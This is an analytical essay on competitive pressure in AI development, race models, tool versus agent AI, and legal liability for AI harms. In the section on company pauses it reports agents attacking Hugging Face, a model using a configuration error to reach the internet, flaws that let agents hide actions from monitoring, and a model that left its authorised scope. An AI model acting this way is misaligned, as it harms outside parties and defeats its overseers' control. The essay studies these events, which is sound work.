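*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole society. It argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power or conspires against anyone, because AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for them in one role after another, and institutions that keep people in those roles lose to institutions that don't.

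Suppose a bank uses AI to recommend which small businesses should get loans, and a loan officer checks every recommendation. A rival drops the check for small loans, so it can answer in a minute instead of a week. The first bank starts to lose customers, so it drops the check too. Later one of them lets the system set interest rates, and then choose which industries to lend to. Each step is a new round of the game between Hill and Moss. After ten years the system is running the lending at both banks, although nobody at either bank decided that it should.

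Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect steps like these. A bank can copy a good AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a good loan officer takes years to train. Employing people also involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, which have few equivalents for software. And people stop preparing for work they expect to disappear. If young people no longer train as loan officers, a bank that wants to return the work to people will struggle to find anyone to do it.

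Kulveit and colleagues' deeper worry is that institutions would have less reason to serve people if AI did most of the work and governments relied on taxes from AI companies. Companies now have to care what people want because people do the work and buy the products. In the United States, wages account for about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has historically given governments a reason to provide schools and extend the vote.

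Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might not be able to stop AI from replacing people, because each institution would undermine the others. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, and the resulting laws would help them replace more. In a mild outcome, people are comfortable but decide very little. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

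The early steps of this argument are much stronger than the later ones. Competition between banks is familiar, but we have little experience of governments that don't need their citizens' work. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison. Political scientists have often found that governments with plenty of oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens, which supports the worry. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a lot.

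*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. It isn't obvious that both can happen together, because new models need enormous investment, and households that have lost their wages buy less from the companies that would fund them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI-run businesses would increasingly sell to one another. That is possible, but it is a very different situation from the example of the two banks.

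### Whether oversight is a handicap

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to use those products, and argue that the last step happens only as fast as human institutions change. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before the motors raised productivity much, because the gains came only when owners rearranged their buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

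The two papers disagree most sharply about what competition rewards. Kulveit and colleagues say firms that insist on strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor think a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes to be good business. In the game, those mistakes would lower a firm's payoff as a fine would, without a regulator having to impose one. If dropping the loan officer's check costs a bank more in bad loans than it gains from new customers, its rivals have no reason to copy it.

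For now, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about a lot of work. OpenAI's agents often needed human help to complete longer research tasks, so a company that removed the people would have lost many of the results. This deterrent will weaken if the systems improve. Competition can also reward carelessness long enough to cause great damage before the losses appear. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many American mortgage lenders stopped checking borrowers' incomes, partly because competitors had stopped. They gained customers within weeks and discovered the losses years later.

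### What firms did in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to results that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. That estimate may be too long, since new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, but firms do not appear to be rushing to adopt AI.

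Almost four in five American firms were not using AI and were still in business. For them, AI was still like a mere tool in that they could choose not to use it. But the figure could overstate or understate how free firms are to do without AI. A two-person plumbing firm counts the same as a bank, though the plumbers may have no rival who gains much from AI. A firm that uses a chatbot for its advertisements also counts the same as one that lets AI run its warehouse.

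In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey sells advice about AI, so it had no obvious motive to understate the benefits.

We should expect flat profits if the technology works well and competition passes the gains on to customers, so they don't show that firms are adopting agents out of fear and getting nothing for it. Hill and Moss, for example, both draft contracts faster than before, but both make less money. Firms may also still be paying for the changes that will make agents useful, as the factory owners did with their motors. The survey figure is the share of firms that see any effect, so it would stay at 37 per cent even if the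 effect at those firms had doubled.

Milner and Solstad cite a review of earlier research which found that industries adopt new technology faster when a few big firms don't dominate them. This supports the idea of competitive pressure, but firms in such industries may be afraid of their rivals or just keener to find real savings, so the finding doesn't help much in showing whether competition forces them to adopt.

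A 2023 study of social media suggests a better method. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues asked American students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok for four weeks. If everyone else stayed on it, they wanted about $59 on average. But they would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Many of them used TikTok even though they wished it didn't exist, because being the only one without it was worse.

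Researchers could put the same two questions to managers about AI. In the original game, Hill would want a payment of at least 1 to give up the software while Moss kept it, but would pay up to 1 for a ban that covered both firms. If joint adoption earned Hill 3.5, it would want at least 0.5 to accept the same ban. A manager who would pay for a ban mainly fears her rivals, while one who would want compensation expects to gain from the technology even when everybody has it.

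## Governing advanced AI under competitive pressure

A manager who would pay for a ban on AI still needs someone to impose it or rivals to agree to it. The companies that build the most advanced systems have the same problem with higher stakes, because some people expect whoever develops more advanced AI first to gain an enormous advantage. Without an imposed limit or an agreement, these companies could all hurry even if they all preferred a slower, safer pace.

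### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of this situation. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

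Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* stands for how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If *n* teams all choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. One team now considers cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*:

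1. The cut raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the winning project succeeds with probability *s* and a rival's success is worth *e* less than its own. The cut therefore gains the team about *εse*/*µ*.
3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.
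4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more, which produce these risks when *µ* is 1:

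| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team knows them all | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In this model, the risk of disaster rises with more teams and more enmity between them and, surprisingly, with more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the second, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity. If the lead is 0.1 and the enmity is 1, its AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams give up more safety.

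The importance of skill also affects safety. If *µ* were 2 instead of 1, two ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 would choose complete safety, because cutting corners would gain them too little. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards methods that don't reward risk-taking. They also suggest building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the values of *µ* and *e* for real companies. The model also has a single finish line, whereas an essay in Lawfare argues that competition in AI has none and that rivals quickly copy what a leader knows. Precautions also don't always slow development. Few customers would want a programming agent that keeps deleting their files, and a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety just to make their systems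 work.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Enmity is fixed in the model, but people can increase it by how they talk. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including careless development and a greater risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him as saying that the story that China is racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

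Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, he argues that China's leaders mainly want AI to spread through the economy, and that the real race is between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds evidence from Chinese policy. The government's main AI plan doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would require. The article repeats a report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

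The evidence is good but not conclusive. The Transformer article draws on a paper its writer wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. A government might also hide a military programme, although Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country yet shows the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race.

Whether a false story can start a real race depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. Rumours change nothing in the original game between the two law firms, but they can do harm in the version with unreliable software. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a reason to think superintelligence resembles the second version. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first.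 But on those assumptions, a race could cause a war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, or the decay of liberal democracy. A state that puts survival first should therefore be willing to hold back if its rival does. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) also doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for racing anyway. In 2024 he argued that a healthy American lead would leave time to work on safety at the critical moment, and that America could set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race model partly supports him, since leaders in it take more care when their lead is bigger. But the model assigns leads at random, whereas a country that tries to build one gives its rival a reason to speed up. Rendall and colleagues add that China might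 attack before America finished, and that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

### When one company holds back

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the behaviour of the leading team in the race model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. The model predicts the most danger when rivals are level, a situation in which Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing.

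A defender of the change can argue that a company that stops alone leaves the race to less careful ones. In the model, one team dropping out lowers the risk slightly, from 80 per cent with five teams to 75 per cent with four. But the model assumes that all the teams are equally careless. The defence works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and outsiders can't easily check that.

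Later in the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Then in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

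A company in a race can stop even while its rivals carry on. Anthropic released a new model that same September, and Google announced one the day before OpenAI resumed. But the pauses were short, and the companies themselves decided when their repairs were good enough. A brief stop to fix a fault can be part of competing. OpenAI also had its own reasons to fix the problem, since it has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

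In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

A company would show more restraint if it gave up something valuable without having an accident to respond to. OpenAI came closer to this when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But customers might also have punished a faulty release, so even this decision could have been ordinary caution.

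### Slowing down together

Companies that don't want to stop alone might agree to slow down together. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it.

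The first step is the easiest because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. It could still make a later agreement possible, since companies are more likely to keep to a limit if somebody can see who is breaking it. The second step is harder because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so the companies may need a government's permission.

They are unlikely to get much encouragement from Washington. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. That delay is some evidence that a company can be careful without a pact, but it doesn't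 show that Meta would be careful when a rival was about to overtake it.

An agreement that some companies refuse to join could still help a little. If three of the five teams in the model merged, leaving three in the race, the risk at full enmity would fall from 80 to 67 per cent. Halving the enmity between the remaining teams would lower it to 33 per cent.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the White House's announcement that the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing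 advanced models before release, and that he said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He also said that the two countries would keep competing.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. In the race model, information about capabilities makes hostile rivals less careful, which is a reason for caution about sharing it. But a government can share testing methods and warnings of accidents without revealing how strong its best model is. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, because whoever finished first would be more likely to know how to control the result.

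### Rules that bind everyone

A binding rule can make a race safer without changing who wins it. If an inspector makes two evenly matched teams with an enmity of 1 keep their safety at 0.9, each still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.45, so both should welcome the inspector. This may partly explain why OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, though a national law might also spare it from stricter state ones.

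The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. A company that expected to gain far more by finishing first might pay the fine and continue, just as the law firms ignored a fine that was too small. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat. That power is less useful against a model that a company keeps inside its own laboratory, which can still cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

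American law is weaker. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. An earlier Californian bill would have made developers test their most powerful models before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that talk of an arms race has also encouraged politicians to sacrifice regulation at the national level.

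Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has its greatest practical importance for national regulation. If the leading competitors are mostly American companies, one national law could bind most of them, and none would fall behind the others by obeying it. But if China is close behind and willing to cut corners, the same law could make America lose its lead. Congress could reduce that danger by starting with duties that take little time, such as reporting incidents and admitting inspectors.

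Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. A voluntary promise can work if each company would keep it as long as the others did, and an auditor would help by showing each company that the others were complying. If a company gains by breaking its promise whatever the others do, a penalty is also needed.

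### Keeping AI a tool by design

Governments and companies could also limit what kind of AI anyone builds. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential proposal to build AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which shows drivers the best route but lets them ignore it, whereas an agent would take the route itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so that even a very powerful AI could stop after explaining its answer.

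In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler developed the related idea of a collection of AI services, each with a limited task, that together could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could. One service might draw a bridge, for example, while another checks the loads and a third estimates the cost, without any of them pursuing a long-term goal. In 2025 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals of its own. It could also guard against harm from another AI system by estimating how likely the system's next action is to do harm and blocking that action if the risk is too high.

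Karnofsky was right that proposing an action can be separated from carrying it out, since Codex can ask the user before it runs a command. But this safeguard is fragile, because changing a permission setting is enough to remove it.

A system that only gives answers can also be more dangerous than it looks. Commenters under Karnofsky's proposal discussed an example in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?*. A medical program searches for the report that will most reliably rid a patient of a disease. It produces one so horrifying that the patient kills himself, which eliminates the disease. The program only printed a report, but it chose that report for its effect on the reader. A safer design would choose the answer for its accuracy and decide separately how to present it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a capable tool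 for the best plan, the best plan may well be one that the tool carries out itself.

### Whether agents outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI would lose to agent AI. He gave one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

The economic argument for AI agents is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would usually be happy not to drive. A person who approves each step also becomes a bottleneck. If human review takes half of a job's time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of one person and one program. At first the person made the team stronger, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

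He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns and reasons better when it can choose what to study, how long to compute and what to look up. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only give advice.

Products released since then support the claim about demand. AI companies now sell agents that edit files and run programs, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they do so because it makes business sense and users want them. The claim about human bottlenecks has less support so far, since OpenAI's agents still often needed help with longer research tasks. Chess suggests that this could change as the systems improve.

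The evidence for Gwern's prediction about intelligence is mixed. Language models got most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is the sort of training he associated with tools. More recent gains fit his prediction better, since they came partly from reinforcement learning and from letting models work for longer on hard problems. But Gwern's definition of "action" includes even a network's choice of which part of its input to concentrate on, and a system can make choices like that and still only give its user an answer. His argument is a reason to expect the best tools to work like agents internally, but it doesn't show that a model has to be able to send emails or delete folders to be intelligent.

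The proof has a similar gap. An agent that can hold back is at least as capable as a tool, but it is as safe as a tool only if it holds back when it should. OpenAI's agents, for example, could have left Hugging Face alone but did not.

Tool AI seems technically possible for many purposes, and the main obstacle is competition. A hospital may be content with a program that suggests a diagnosis, because a doctor has to see the patient anyway. But a software company whose rival's agents write code all night will find it much harder to insist on approving each of its own agents' commands. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or even stop agents, though he thought the pressure to use them would remain.

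### Users, systems and incentives

The instrumental view, the quasi-agent view and the worry about competition lead to different rules. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide on loans to small businesses. If the agent is a tool, the rules would naturally apply to the people who make and use it. The bank should train its staff, check a sample of the decisions and give reasons to the customers it turns down. Regulation of tools can still be strict. Cars are tools, and governments license drivers and require manufacturers to fit brakes.

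If an AI system is a quasi-agent, good instructions are not enough, because it may fill gaps in them in ways nobody expected. A regulator should also limit what the system can do. The regulator might forbid it to change its own permissions or move money, and require tests of what it does when an easy but unapproved route to its target is available. The case for these measures doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind, and someone who thinks it is only an unreliable tool has nearly as much reason to want them.

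If the main problem is competition, both sets of rules will fail unless they also apply to the bank's rivals. The remedy is to reduce what banks gain by dropping human checks, for instance by requiring all of them to have a person review loans above a certain size. This requirement would be worth having even if the software were as simple as a thermostat.

The Hugging Face attack mainly shows the need for limits on systems, since better instructions to users would not have stopped it. Anthropic's decision to abandon its promise to pause was a problem of incentives, and restricting what Claude can do would not have prevented it.

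## Who is responsible for what an AI system does

Even good rules won't prevent every accident. Codex might delete the only copy of a user's wedding photographs even though neither she nor OpenAI asked it to. Somebody still has to bear the loss, and people may also want somebody to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He assumed that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by providing a manual that describes what the machine will do. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

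One of Matthias's examples of a learning machine is a robot pet that adjusts its walk to save its battery. It learns that galloping uses less power, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias thought such errors were unavoidable, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. He also thought people wouldn't give up these machines, and that it would be unjust to blame anyone for what they couldn't control.

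Codex fits this description only partly. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so OpenAI can test the same model its customers will use, but no test can cover every folder on every computer.

The size of the gap depends on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge, such as the share of lifts that work almost perfectly, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work. But people are often responsible for risks they know only statistically. A haulage firm that sends out fifty lorries with worn brakes can't tell which one will crash, but it is still to blame when one does. The maker of the robot pet might not foresee galloping, but it could foresee that a robot experimenting with its movements might knock over a child. Experience also narrows the gap. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly say that nobody would expect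 its agents to break into outside computers.

The remaining cases involve kinds of harm that no careful person would have expected. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes these cases look more troubling than they are. In England, the keeper of a dog that kills a neighbour's sheep usually has to pay for them, even if the dog had never shown any interest in sheep. The keeper may deserve no blame, and the dog's agency doesn't affect who pays.

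### Whether makers can disown their machines

The American philosopher Deborah Johnson thinks that those who speak of a responsibility gap separate machines too readily from the people behind them. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), she argued that artefacts carry the intentions of those who design and use them. A landmine may kill someone years after the soldier who laid it has died, but only because people meant it to kill whoever stepped on it.

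This works well for the landmine but less well for the robot pet, since nobody intended the pet to gallop. Johnson's later paper *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) handles such cases better. It argues that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. If engineers can't predict what a machine will do, other people can forbid them to release it or hold them responsible for the results.

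Matthias could reply that there may be no safer machine to choose, and that some jobs can't be done without one. That reply has some force for a clinic that uses diagnostic software because it can't get a pathologist, but less for the company that sells the software, which decides what to build and what to promise. Competitive pressure may explain why the company released a product early, but courts don't usually excuse a haulage firm for worn brakes just because its competitors also have them.

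Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller warned in 2008 that describing computers as autonomous moral agents would draw attention away from the people who design and deploy them. Companies have an obvious reason to encourage this, but calling a system an agent doesn't by itself free them from liability. A waiter is an agent in the fullest sense, and his employer still pays when he spills soup on a customer. A manufacturer can also use the word "tool" as an excuse, by saying that it only made the system and that the user is responsible for any harm.

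### Risky agents without intentions

Many laws make liability depend on what someone knew or intended. If software has no intentions, a company might escape liability by giving software work that people used to do. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes to prevent this with two methods that courts already apply to people.

The law can judge what an AI program does without deciding whether it really intends anything, and there are two ways to do so. One is to ascribe intentions to the program, in which case a court would presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to judge conduct by an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done. Under that standard, a driver who hits a cyclist while daydreaming is negligent even though he meant no harm.

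The program itself never pays. Ayres and Balkin describe three ways in which people and companies become liable:

- Someone who uses a program to act for them is bound by what it does. If a shop's purchasing program orders 500 umbrellas, the shop can't cancel the contract on the ground that nobody there knew about it.
- Someone who designs, trains or supervises a program carelessly is liable for the harm that results, much as a manufacturer is liable for a badly designed ladder.
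- Someone who offers a program for others to use must make it reasonably safe in ordinary circumstances.

In general, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a person with a program. If the law requires a human financial adviser to put the client's interests first, a company that gives the same advice through software must meet the same standard.

Ayres and Balkin use "agent" in roughly its legal sense. They believe current systems have no intentions, but their proposal would work almost as well if the systems did, because the court wouldn't have to look for them. Margaryan and Chalmers could both accept the proposal.

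Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers what a person was actually thinking. People who could be punished for honest mistakes might keep quiet about matters of public importance. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, but its developer can be. A company that expected a lawsuit over every false sentence might make its chatbot refuse to discuss living people. Ayres and Balkin think a duty of reasonable care is flexible enough to avoid this. They are probably right about what the law would require, but a cautious company may make its chatbot refuse more than it has to.

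### A false accusation

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included a false claim that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

American law requires a public figure to show "actual malice", meaning that whoever published the statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. It makes little sense to ask this about ChatGPT if it has no knowledge or intentions, and nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence. Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a defective product, not to a careless reporter. On their approach the case would go roughly as follows:

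1. The court asks whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Did it choose its training data sensibly, test for false accusations, filter them and fix problems as they came to light?
2. It asks whether OpenAI warned users. A warning is necessary where the risk is high, but it doesn't excuse a careless design.
3. If other companies adapted the model or offered it to the public, each answers for its own part.
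4. If the journalist published the accusation, the court asks whether he should have checked it first. If he had set out to get defamatory material whether or not it was true, that would count as actual malice.

In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. It found no actual malice, and it also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, because the company had worked to reduce errors and had warned users. The journalist had soon discovered that the accusation was false and published nothing. Walters would therefore probably have lost under Ayres and Balkin's standard too.

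An objective standard makes companies careful without compensating everyone they harm. Suppose a filter would cost a developer $2 million a year and prevent 100 false accusations, each doing $50,000 of damage. A reasonable company would install it to prevent $5 million of damage. If the filter would prevent only ten accusations, or $500,000 of damage, a reasonable company could do without it, and the ten victims would get nothing. Under strict liability, where the company pays whether or not it was careless, they would get $500,000 in total.

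The comparison with a product is also hard to reconcile with Ayres and Balkin's own rule about replacing people. If a human researcher had answered the journalist's question by making up a crime, her employer would probably have been liable even if it had trained her well. Under that comparison, a company that answers with a model has to show only that it designed the model with care.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They point to experiments in which AI agents kept to a goal and formed new strategies. Their approach resembles asking what the system quasi-intends. It could help when a company's software has pursued a harmful plan over many steps, since "accident" would be a poor description of that conduct. People and companies would still be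 responsible for what the system did.

### Two cases about companies

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame a chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

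In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal didn't need a theory of agency to reach this decision, and its reasoning is what Ayres and Balkin would recommend, though the decision doesn't bind other courts.

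The word "agent" was central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court case in California. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and every employer turned him down. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was an agent because employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants.

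The agent in this argument is Workday, the company. It would be an agent even if its software were as mindless as a thermostat, because the term refers to a legal relation between businesses. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells spreadsheets wouldn't be an agent of the employers who use them, since a recruiter who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet still rejects them herself. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Calling Workday an agent widened human liability, the opposite of what Johnson and Miller feared.

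### Software as a product

European lawmakers have preferred to treat AI as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems and other software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injury, property damage and loss of personal data caused by a defective product, without proof of negligence. If a defect makes a coding agent first sold after that date delete a user's wedding photographs, the user should be able to claim the cost of recovering them. National law determines whether the user can also claim for their sentimental value.

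The directive's preamble comes close to answering Matthias directly. It states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The injured child's parents could therefore sue the maker of the robot pet without showing that anyone should have foreseen the galloping. Courts may also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the victim would struggle to prove one.

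But some of the gap remains. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't have helped Mobley or Moffatt. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to make other kinds of lawsuits over harm from AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

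The EU's AI Act divides duties between the "provider" who develops a system and the "deployer" who uses it. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) found no widely adopted and binding legal definition of agentic AI, and it argues that the Act's division fails when companies build agents out of parts. For example, a shop might download a free model, run it in a loop and give it access to the customer database. The model's developer couldn't foresee what the resulting agent would do. That is a problem for a law that assigns fixed roles, but it seems fairly clear that the shop should answer if the agent deletes the database, because the shop decided to give it access.

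### Whether AI should be a legal person

Another solution would be to let the AI system itself own property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. A legal person doesn't need a mind, since companies are legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could compensate for any damage they caused.

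Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but that doing so would be a mistake. People could use the system to shield themselves from liability, leaving their victims with a claim against something that had no money and would not suffer from losing. Gervais and Nay think legal personhood is unnecessary, because attributing the system's conduct to people has the same practical effect.

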